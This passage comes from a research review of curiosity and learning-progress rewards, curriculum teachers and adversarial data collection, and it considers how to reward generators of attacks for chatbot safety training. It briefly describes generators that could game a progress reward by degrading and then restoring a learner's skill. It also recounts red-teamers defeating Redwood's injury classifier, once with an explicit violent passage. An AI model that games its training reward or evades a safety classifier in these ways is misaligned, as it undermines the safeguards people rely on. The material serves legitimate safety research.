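In one experiment, researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the last room consistently. One of the two versions they tested measured prediction error only on features related to the agent's own actions, so it should have ignored distractions the agent couldn't influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this protection fails when the agent can change the channel itself. A generator of adversarial examples is in the same position, because it can write another ambiguous request at any time.

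Rewarding progress was the first proposed remedy, but a crude measure of progress may not be enough. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

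| What the agent sought | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Large prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Error above the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

A model that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would score 7.07, so the error-seeking agent had learned essentially nothing about the half of the grid where learning was possible. The progress-seeking agent did far better but still did worse than random movement, which is a strong baseline on an open grid with no walls. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise from measuring progress on a single observation. The choice of observation probably contributed too, because the reward compared the error on a pattern before and after an update on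 that same pattern. A small update nearly always reduces that error, even if the pattern is random. Oudeyer and colleagues had already warned that measuring progress around a single experience is sensitive to chance, which is why they averaged over many.

The most successful practical reward subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training. This makes it resemble regret measured against the performance this learner can reach, which would remove the incentive behind regret stagnation. Bhaskara and Wang obtain the estimate from a second network that learns to predict the error left after each update. On the random cells, the estimate was within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps, while the world model took 13,400 steps to bring its error below 3.

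Two features of the experiment make this look easier than it would be elsewhere. All the random cells were equally random, so one estimate of the unavoidable error was correct for half the grid. And the second network learns from current errors rather than those that will remain after training. On the fixed patterns, its estimate of the unavoidable error rose for about the first 500 steps, then fell as the world model improved. If training reduces a weakness very slowly, as with family D in the invented example, the estimate could stay close to the current error for a long time, keeping the reward close to zero.

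### Progress towards goals

A robot may predict exactly how far its throw will miss a basket and still be unable to hit it. For agents that set themselves goals, researchers therefore reward changes in competence, such as the success rate on a goal, rather than changes in prediction accuracy. *MAGELLAN* does this for language-model agents. Competence is also the more natural measure for a chatbot under attack, because the chatbot's task is to respond properly.

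Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the absolute change in performance, as *MAGELLAN* does. If the reward is the improvement itself, an agent that starts to forget a skill gets a negative reward for practising it and so avoids it. They argue that people explore more when their performance drops. In one experiment they cite, the share of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of an unannounced change in the task, then slowly fell back. They also note that the field has no agreed formula for learning progress.

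Taking the absolute value rewards chance variation when success rates come from few attempts. If success at an activity is a coin flip, the change in success rate from one block of eight attempts to the next averages zero, but the absolute change averages about 20 percentage points. With blocks of 100 attempts, it still averages nearly 6 points. So unless the developer corrects for chance, a reward based on absolute change brings back a weak form of the noisy television problem.

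Rewarding the absolute value of learning progress carries a further risk in adversarial training. A curious agent that returns to a fading skill will practise it and recover, but a separate generator would get as much reward for examples that make the learner worse as for examples that improve it. The generator could also be rewarded twice by damaging a skill and then restoring it.

### People choosing what to learn

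Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people follow learning progress without being told to. Online, 382 participants guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters from four families liked. In the first family, one visible feature determined which food a monster liked. The second added an irrelevant feature, and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants had 250 trials in which they chose the family each time.

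About half of the participants were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. This group spent 37% of its trials on the random family, compared with 23% for the group without a learning goal and the 25% expected from even choice. The instruction to learn thus pushed people towards the random family, the human equivalent of the noisy television. However, the group given this instruction also ended with higher average accuracy (79% against 76%).

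Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the success rate on a family and the change in that rate, both calculated from recent trials. For more than 70% of the participants, a model with both measures fitted better than a model with either alone. But people differed widely, and the average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups. The result is therefore evidence that many people respond to progress, but not that progress dominates human choice.

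The most relevant comparison is between participants who chose mainly by success rate, preferring families on which they made more mistakes, and participants who chose mainly by progress. The error-seekers behaved much like a generator with a failure reward. Both groups liked difficult families, but the error-seekers moved increasingly to the random family after about 80 trials. By the end, 64% of the progress-seekers had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-seekers. But Ten and colleagues sorted people by their choices instead of assigning them strategies, and people who learn quickly may also be better at noticing their own progress.

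The random family also exposes a weakness of the learnability score. Participants choose between two foods, so their success rate on random preferences stays at 50%, which keeps p(1 − p) at its maximum. A teacher that chose families by this score would stay with the random one indefinitely, because the score on every other family falls as the participant improves.

Studies of simpler choices agree with the modelling. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning faster there. Their 2024 study, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game preferred activities that were newer to them and offered more progress. In both studies, novelty influenced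 choices separately from learning progress. Some developers also reward novelty in models that search for chatbot failures.

### Language models in the same position

When language models choose what to practice, they behave differently from most people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in an alchemy game. On each of 144 trials, the player picked one of six potions and tried to find its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients. The trials were followed by a test on all the potions, which the human players had not expected.

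People brewed their chosen potion correctly on 40% of practice trials and scored 64% on the practised potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during practice but worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. Four of the five models were more likely than people to concentrate on a few potions or stick with the last one, and runs of the same model varied less than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, with a nearly perfect test score. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop at the test but did not remove it.

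These models date from 2025, and Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. None of the models received a reward for learning progress, so the experiment shows their default behaviour. If a language model favours what has already worked without being instructed to, a reward for successful attacks would reinforce an existing tendency to narrow. The similarity between runs also suggests that a developer can't count on variety from running many copies of one generator.

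### What carries over to adversarial training

The most transferable idea is to compare a learner's results only with its own earlier results on the same kind of example. Later curriculum algorithms for simulated agents use this idea directly. But adversarial training differs from the curiosity experiments in several ways, most of which make the idea harder to apply.

The curious agents faced no opponent. The toy in the simulated room didn't adapt to stay unpredictable, and a robot lost nothing when it stopped exploring the toy. An attacker can keep using a kind of attack after the generator has dropped it for lack of progress. The agents' errors, such as never learning to hit a toy, were also harmless, whereas a chatbot with a similar gap in its training may fail when it matters. The experiments measured how much the agents learned in total or on a chosen skill, and none of them weighted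 failures by severity.

The regions were also easier to find. Ten and colleagues gave their participants four labelled families, and the AIBO had five numbers for actions and three for sensations, which an algorithm can split at any value. Written requests have no such dimensions, so a developer might use a ready-made grid, such as the 120 combinations of risk and attack style in *DACE*. But the averaging that Oudeyer and colleagues used needs about 40 results per region, so estimating every cell once would take about 4,800 judged attempts, and the learner would keep changing during them. Larger cells would need fewer attempts but would mix attacks the learner can master with ones it can't.

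The noisy television problem can also arise for a chatbot, even though its training data doesn't contain static. Burda and colleagues note that the environment need not be truly random, because a learner that is too weak, or that can't see everything relevant, produces "exactly the same problem". A chatbot that can't see why a user is asking is in this position, like the agent in the T-mazes. A judge that labels identical responses differently has the same effect. If its labels for some requests amount to coin flips, the failure reward stays at 0.5 and the learnability score at its maximum for as long as the generator keeps writing those requests, while improvement on a separate test with reliable labels would average zero.

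Unlike the robot, a developer can have a judge score the same response several times. A gate could then reject examples on which the judge's scores vary, but it would miss errors the judge makes consistently. A chatbot can learn a consistent mistake as readily as a correct rule, so if the same judge also scores the tests, the generator would be rewarded for learning progress while the chatbot got worse.

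## Curriculum experiments with simulated agents and classifiers

In the curiosity experiments, one agent chose its own experience and learned from it. In curriculum research, a separate program called the teacher chooses what the learner practises next. This is closer to adversarial training, and it lets researchers change the teacher's reward while keeping everything else the same. The results show which examples are worth training on. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a model learns to write examples that earn high scores, because most of these teachers select from a fixed list of tasks or a pool of random ones.

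### Progress signals on a fixed list of tasks

Graves and colleagues modeled their teacher as a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts change over time. Each task was a machine, and its payout was the learner's progress divided by the time the training step took. The teacher became more likely to choose tasks with high recent payouts. The learners were recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, and the team trained ten with each signal.

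In one set of 169 tasks, the network had to copy a sequence of 1 to 13 items between 1 and 13 times. A network trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. The best progress signal, which measured growth in the network's complexity, led to a solution about twice as fast as uniform sampling, where every task comes up equally often. Three other signals did much worse than uniform sampling. On 20 sets of artificial reading questions, the best signal was prediction gain, the improvement on the example the network has just trained on. Most of the others did no better than uniform sampling. Graves and colleagues suspect that uniform sampling is hard to beat because the tasks on which the network is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway.

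Prediction gain was the most consistent signal for conventionally trained networks, although Graves and colleagues also proved that it is biased. Let g be the gradient, the direction and strength with which one example pushes the network's parameters. For a small step, the improvement on that example is proportional to the squared length of g, while the improvement on the whole task is proportional to the squared length of the average g. Leaving out the step size,

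average prediction gain = true progress on the task + variance of g.

Suppose half the examples in the ambiguous family C push a parameter by +1 and the other half by −1. The average push is zero, so the learner makes no progress on the family. Yet the average prediction gain is as high as for a family whose examples all push by +1. Testing on a fresh example of the same task removes this bias but makes the signal noisier, and it didn't help overall in these experiments. But the copying and reading tasks had consistent answers, so the bias could do little harm. A pool with many ambiguous requests would be a harder test of prediction gain.

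Faster learning also does not necessarily produce a better final model. *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (Collier and Beel, 2018) compared prediction gain with hand-made task orders on three sequence-learning problems. Prediction gain was very competitive on learning speed, but task order had only a limited effect on how well the trained network generalised.

### Forgetting and tasks out of reach

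Networks tend to get worse at earlier tasks as they move on to harder ones. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* tested a remedy on networks learning to add numbers of up to nine digits. Its teachers scored each task by the slope of the learner's accuracy over time. Using the absolute value of the slope, so that a task also gets more practice when accuracy on it falls, improved almost every version of the method. When the teacher set only the maximum number of digits, these versions beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. But when the teacher set the length of each number separately, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. Each method had only three runs.

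Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Their agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players need simple tools to obtain better ones, and had to collect whichever of 107 items the teacher named. The teacher kept a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the success rate on each item and measured progress as the difference between them. When the teacher counted only improvements, the agent went through cycles of forgetting and rediscovering many items. When the teacher used the absolute difference, counting declines as well, the agent avoided these cycles and learned to obtain 82 of the items, each in more than 5% of attempts.

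Plain uniform sampling reached only 17 items, but the curriculum accounts for only part of that gap, because the better agent also earned a bonus for collecting items it had not yet mastered. Uniform sampling with the same bonus came second. Kanitscheider and colleagues ran each method once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

The Minecraft study also gives a clear case against the learnability score. An agent can collect jungle wood only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time, and p(1 − p) stays at 0.16. That is higher than the 0.09 for a task on which the agent succeeds 10% of the time and could still improve. Measured progress on jungle wood, by contrast, falls to zero once the agent has mastered it.

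Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, studied training in which some tasks are impossible. A simulated walker had to cross obstacle courses, and a teacher algorithm set features such as the height and spacing of the obstacles. Walkers with short legs could not cross many of the courses. The teacher grouped past courses by their settings and the absolute progress made on them, then drew new courses mostly from the groups with the most progress. Its performance fell less than that of random sampling as the share of impossible courses grew.

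Teachers that rely on progress signals have also done worse than an alternative. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* found that a teacher guided by how well the learner has mastered each task significantly outperformed progress-based teachers on decimal addition. In a set of mazes with obstructed paths, the learner with a progress-based teacher never earned a reward. Theory predicts this weakness when a learner can make no progress on a task until it has mastered another.

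### A teacher trained on many students

The teachers described so far followed fixed rules for turning progress into choices. Lewandowski and colleagues instead trained the teacher by reinforcement learning over many complete runs of a student, then tested it on a new student. The teacher chose starting positions in a maze or goals for a robot arm. It lost a point for every step until the student reached a target level of performance, and its reward also included the change in the student's performance on the target task.

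To isolate the effect of the progress term, the team trained other teachers without it and measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns sooner or better. The area was 26.5 with the term and 20.3 without it in a four-room maze, and 34.6 and 16.5 for the robot arm. A third reward, from earlier work, gave 23.6 in the maze and 14.2 for the arm, although in the maze it was not significantly worse than the reward with the progress term.

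This is good evidence that rewarding a teacher for its student's improvement can work, but the experiment did not compare that reward with one for the student's failure. The teacher also needed useful information about the student. When it saw the student's raw parameters instead of a summary of the student's behaviour, the area in the maze fell to 2.1, even though the reward still included the progress term.

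### Regret estimates that followed success instead

By the early 2020s, most research on environments that adapt to the learner had shifted its focus from learning progress to regret, although developers could usually only estimate regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested those estimates and found that they did not measure regret.

The two common estimates of regret rely on the agent's forecast of how well it will do. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the forecast. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the forecast from the best result the agent has ever achieved on the level. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, with the agent's success rate p spread evenly from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with p(1 − p) and a slight positive correlation with p, although true regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss correlated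 weakly with p(1 − p), but the scatter was so wide that many solved levels scored highly. The likely cause is poor forecasting, since the robot sees only distance readings from its surroundings.

These errors determined what the agents trained on. The table compares two earlier methods, PLR and ACCEL, with the team's own, Sampling For Learnability. PLR keeps a store of high-scoring random levels, and ACCEL also randomly changes them.

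| Method and score | Average success rate on stored levels | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

In the navigation task, Sampling For Learnability generates 5,000 random levels, lets the agent attempt them, and keeps the 100 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It trains the agent on those levels for 50 updates, then starts again. Selection matters because random levels have an average p(1 − p) of only 0.01, so the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on them.

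To measure robustness, the team tested each trained agent on 10,000 new solvable levels, then retested it on the small percentage where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it. With a single robot, all methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained with p(1 − p) did better on their worst levels. These agents also beat those trained with earlier methods when there were several robots at once, on the worst mazes in the standard Minigrid benchmark, and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules vary as well as the layout.

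In the single-robot task, the team also tested a failure reward by removing every unsolvable level and selecting from the rest by 1 − p. This score is close to exact regret, and it was the only one to match the learnability score, p(1 − p), on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Without the filter, it performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels.

A simpler substitute for the gate sets the score to zero whenever the agent never succeeds, which gives the truncated failure reward that *Absolute Zero* uses for language models. It performed about as well as p(1 − p) in the navigation task but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Giving equal scores to all levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always worked less well than p(1 − p) in both environments, but better than the regret estimates. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding levels that the agent always or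 never solves, and favoring levels with success rates near one half added more.

The method needs extra attempts to estimate p. These added only about four minutes to a 42-minute training run because the simulator handles thousands of levels in parallel, but each attempt by a language model takes much more compute. Rutherford and colleagues also restrict the score to pass-or-fail tasks without randomness, which excludes cases like the jungle wood.

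### Exact regret and later methods

Even exact regret can keep an agent on levels where it can't improve. Beukman and colleagues tested this regret stagnation in several settings besides the lever game. When exact regret was used to choose between ordinary mazes and T-mazes with a hidden goal, the agent trained almost entirely on the T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, where the teacher could blindfold the agent, the agent trained almost entirely blindfolded but still solved many test mazes, so stagnation does not always ruin learning.

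Their robot experiment compares regret with a failure reward. In some levels, a simulated robot had to walk forward while the level disturbed its movements. In others, it received a large reward or penalty depending on whether it performed an arbitrary action that it had no way of knowing. The table gives the average score over ten runs for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Levels with highest regret | Levels with lowest score | Staged method |
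|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Selecting the levels with the lowest scores is a form of failure reward, and it failed in the same way as regret. Under both methods, the robots kept guessing at the hidden action. They learned to walk under the staged method, which sets aside levels once the agent has settled on its behaviour there. The learnability score would not reliably prevent this problem either, since an agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time.

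Later research has not found a single best score. In 2025, Monette and colleagues tested their method with several scores. In Minigrid, where they could calculate exact regret, using it as the score produced by far the most robust agents on worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where they could not calculate it, their method beat earlier ones only when it used the learnability score. They also extended the learnability score to games with more than two outcomes. The extended score multiplies the spread of the agent's results on a level by a factor that is largest when the agent's average result on that level is close to its average over all stored levels. With this score, their method beat the strongest earlier method in Craftax, a more complex survival game.

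In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) tried to reward a level for how much training on it helps the agent on other levels. After each round of training, their method measures how much the estimated regret fell on the levels it uses next and credits that fall to the levels it just used. This resembles measured gain but needs no separate trial runs. However, every level in a round receives the same credit, whether or not it helped. The method also improves the regret estimate by adding the agent's error in predicting what will happen next.

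On 12 test mazes, the average success rate was 49% for the ACCEL baseline, 40% with only the credit for other levels added, 65% with only the better regret estimate added, and 70% with both. The gain from 65% to 70% is only about one standard error, so the experiment is strong evidence for the better regret estimate but weak evidence for the credit. In a separate navigation test with three runs, the full method performed about as well as sampling by p(1 − p).

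### Avoiding noisy labels in classifiers

The problem of family C appears in a simple form in image classification, because large datasets contain many wrong labels. The usual measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the image's label. A teacher that picks the examples with the highest loss will pick many mislabelled images.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, corrected for this with a second model. They first trained a small reference model on separate held-out data. At each step, they drew a large batch of candidates and trained the classifier only on those with the highest values of

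reducible loss = classifier's current loss − reference model's loss.

The second term estimates the irreducible loss, which would remain even after good training. Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog", and the classifier and the reference model both give that label a probability of 2%. Both losses are 3.9, so the reducible loss is zero. For an unusual but correctly labelled cat, the classifier might give the correct label a probability of 20% and the reference model 80%. The reducible loss is then 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Selecting by reducible loss therefore picks the unusual cat instead of the mislabelled image, which has the higher loss.

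The formula comes from measured gain. Mindermann and colleagues asked which example e would most improve predictions on the held-out data H if the classifier, already trained on data D, also learned e. For an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

ln P(H | e, D) − ln P(H | D) = ln P(e | H, D) − ln P(e | D).

The left side is the gain on H from learning e, and the right side is the reduction in loss on e from learning H. A developer can therefore train once on H and test on every candidate, instead of training on every candidate and testing on H. The practical method also replaces the model trained on both H and D with the fixed reference model, so it only approximates the gain.

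On Clothing-1M, a dataset of about a million web images, many of them mislabeled, the method reached the accuracy of uniform sampling in 18 times fewer steps and finished 2 percentage points higher. Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 curiosity reward uses the same kind of subtraction, but estimates the unavoidable error during training instead of in advance. It has a similar weakness. If the reference model fails on a rare kind of example, such as family D, the classifier gets little practice on that kind.

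### Training on weaker attacks

Adversarial training of image classifiers generates new examples by altering existing ones. An attack changes the pixels of a training image in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's loss, within a limit that keeps the image looking the same to a person. The classifier then trains on the altered image with its original label. The standard method runs the attack for a fixed number of steps to raise the loss as much as it can, which amounts to rewarding model failure on each image separately.

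Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that the strongest attacks can hurt training. While the classifier is still weak, a full-strength attack can push an image so deep into the classifier's region for another class that altered images of one class mix with ordinary images of the other. Their method trains the classifier on milder failures by stopping the attack as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, or a few steps later. It allows more extra steps as training continues.

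Under full-strength attacks, the resulting classifiers were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and they were more accurate on ordinary images. So training on the most damaging examples was not necessary for resisting the most damaging attacks. Those examples were too hard for the classifier at that stage. A check for correct labels would not detect this problem, because the images were correctly labelled and possible to classify.

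### From selecting examples to generating them

The image attacks stay varied because each one starts from a different training image and can't move far from it. This may not apply to chatbots, because a language model that writes attacks from scratch has no such starting points and can return to the same idea each time.

Selecting from random levels also limits the damage from a faulty score. Suppose 5 of 5,000 random levels wrongly receive the highest scores. A teacher that keeps the top 100 wastes 5% of its choices on them, but a generator trained on the same score can learn to produce only levels like those five. The learnability score's good results in the navigation task therefore don't show that it would be a good reward for a generator.

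Rutherford and colleagues report that, for simulated agents, random generation followed by selection has overtaken level generators trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one in PAIRED. But they warn that it may fail when the space of possible levels is so large that random generation rarely produces a valid one. This problem is extreme for text. A random string of words is almost never a plausible request, let alone a successful attack, so someone has to write the examples before a teacher can select among them.

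## Data written by people to make models fail

Unlike random generators, people can write plausible text. In adversarial data collection, a paid writer reads a passage, writes a question about it and the correct answer, and then sees the model's answer. The writer usually earns a bonus if the model is wrong, which makes the writer a generator rewarded for model failure. If the model is right, the writer can use its answer to devise a harder question. Other people check the labels to filter out incorrect ones. Some projects train only on examples the model got wrong, while others also include those it got right.

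### A randomised study of question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 people to three groups to write questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Because the assignment was random, any differences between the groups' data should come only from how it was collected. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model trained to find answers in a passage, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without seeing a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and writers in the first two groups could double their pay by earning another $0.15 for each question their model got wrong.

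The team also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. They built three training sets, each with as many questions per passage as had fooled BERT: the questions that fooled BERT, a random sample of everything the same group wrote, and a random sample of the ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The team trained three models on each set and tested them on three adversarial test sets from earlier work and 12 other question-answering datasets. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged here from the published scores.

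| Trained model and tests | Ordinary questions | Questions meant to fool BERT | Questions that did fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial tests | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| BERT, other datasets | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial tests | 24 | 34 | 33 |
| RoBERTa, other datasets | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| ELECTRA, adversarial tests | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| ELECTRA, other datasets | 36 | 34 | 30 |

Training on questions written to fool BERT improved results on the adversarial tests, especially for RoBERTa, and slightly worsened them on the other datasets. The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, where adversarial questions often helped, but DROP was also collected adversarially. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered the average score in every comparison. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

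The adversarial questions lowered performance even when mixed with ordinary data. RoBERTa averaged 47% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average to 42%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 48%.

Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. The team had people check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if too many of the checked questions were faulty. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so selecting questions that the model appears to fail raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of all questions have wrong labels, and the model appears to fail on 25% of questions, including all the mislabelled ones. Then 20% of the selected questions are mislabelled.

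The questions that fooled BERT also covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else. This shift away from dates helps an auditor looking for weaknesses, but a model trained only on the successful questions gets little practice with dates.

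### Twenty rounds with an updated model

One round of collection may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Three groups of writers each produced 550 sentences per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round on all the sentences that group had written. At least three other people labelled every sentence. The team dropped sentences without strong agreement among the labels and kept the rest, whether or not they had fooled the model.

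The test consisted of 979 sentences that researchers had written without a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then lost its advantage. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still judged a small number of them better value than many ordinary ones.

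This result is more favourable than that of the question-answering study partly because that study ran only one round. Updating the model probably helped too. Writers kept fooling the fixed model at about the same rate but fooled the updated one less and less often, so they had to find new ideas. On a similarity score where lower means more varied, sentences written against the updated model scored 39.5, compared with 41.2 for ordinary sentences and 41.9 for those written against the fixed model. But data written against the fixed model also beat ordinary data after 20 rounds, so updating can't explain the whole advantage.

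The third difference is how narrow the task was. The writers worked on only ten paragraphs, with about 700 accepted sentences for each, and the test used the same ten. On two outside datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data left the model's accuracy about the same as before. Neither study found a general benefit on unrelated data, so the two agree more than their main results suggest.

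Because the team checked every label and kept unsuccessful attempts, their adversarial data resembles all the questions written to fool BERT more than only the ones that succeeded. The experiment therefore supports paying people to look for failures, but not discarding everything the model got right.

Some of the benefit also carried over to ALBERT, another language model, which no writer had tried to fool. It reached 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with the data written against the updated model, or about 16% fewer errors.

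### The injury classifier

Of these projects, the one closest to safety training came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to continue stories by one sentence and a classifier to block any continuation in which someone was injured. They counted any injury the classifier approved as a catastrophic failure and aimed to avoid even one.

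Contractors wrote passages that described an injury, and the interface accepted a passage only once the classifier's injury score for it fell below 5%. The team then used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful passages, and later gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Every classifier trained on 166,210 passages, and for adversarial training, adversarial passages replaced some of the ordinary ones. This table compares the classifier without adversarial training to the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

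| Measure | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the work an attacker had to do without making the classifier block more harmless text. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests that the training fixed old weaknesses without adding many new ones. Still, a contractor with the tool needed less than half an hour to find a failure, so the classifier remained far from the original aim.

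The results on ordinary samples give little evidence about whether training helped on them. The team had set a very strict threshold, which blocked a quarter of harmless continuations but left even the first classifier with only two misses. The test therefore could not have reliably detected a halving of the failure rate.

Later that year, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a less favourable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool to write a passage with an explicit, violent death, which took about 40 minutes. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

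Ziegler's explanations involve all three problems that recur in this research. Many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Coverage suffered because the team told contractors to get the lowest possible score on a passage that still counted as injurious. They responded with borderline injuries, such as a passing hint at something that happened the day before, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones.

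The classifier also learned little from the examples it got. With the cut-off at 50% instead of the strict threshold, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of held-out passages written with the tool, although about two-thirds of them described injuries. Ziegler attributes this to using a small model with only about 6,000 adversarial examples. If the team had measured learning after each batch, it could have noticed the problem while the contractors were still writing.

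He also suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising quirks of the contractors' passages. If so, the rise from 13 to 26 minutes overstates how well the classifier would resist an attacker with a different style. He recommended retraining after many small batches, so that familiar tactics stop working, and rewarding contractors for finding severe failures. He thinks the team's own choices could explain the weak result, so the project did not show that adversarial training can't work.

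### Evidence from newer models

None of these projects paid people for measured gain, so they can't show what people would write under that incentive. Only the injury classifier concerned safety, and the models were small by current standards (the injury classifier had 304 million parameters). Human-written examples are still used, though. In an interview reported in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner described combining model-written examples, which covered more topics, with human-written ones, which he considered more nuanced.

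A more recent experiment supports training on failures, although nobody wrote its examples to fool a model. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had language models attempt existing problems several times, then trained the models with GRPO on different tenths of the set. The table shows the gain in test accuracy on grade-school mathematics, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
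|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The hardest problems gave the largest gains, but random selection came within five points. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, the advantage over random selection ranged from 4 to 15 points. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a much harder mathematics test, but it had only 15 questions and the difference from random selection was one question.

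When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest tenth of the mathematics problems, its attempts had the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty once, before training, and the model soon mastered the easier problems while the hard ones kept producing mixed results. So selecting problems by failure can work well when they have reliable answers and are within the learner's reach, but adversarial writers have no particular reason to write problems that meet either condition.

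People can also make training data harder without looking for a model's failures. For *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), Huang, Liao and colleagues had one person operate a robot while another moved objects and changed the instructions. In the hardest setting, with the table at an extreme height, a robot trained on these demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 13% for one trained on ordinary demonstrations. But only the adversarial data included varied table heights, so the disturbances can't account for the whole difference. The second person also had no model to fool, so the result supports using varied, difficult demonstrations rather than rewarding model failure.

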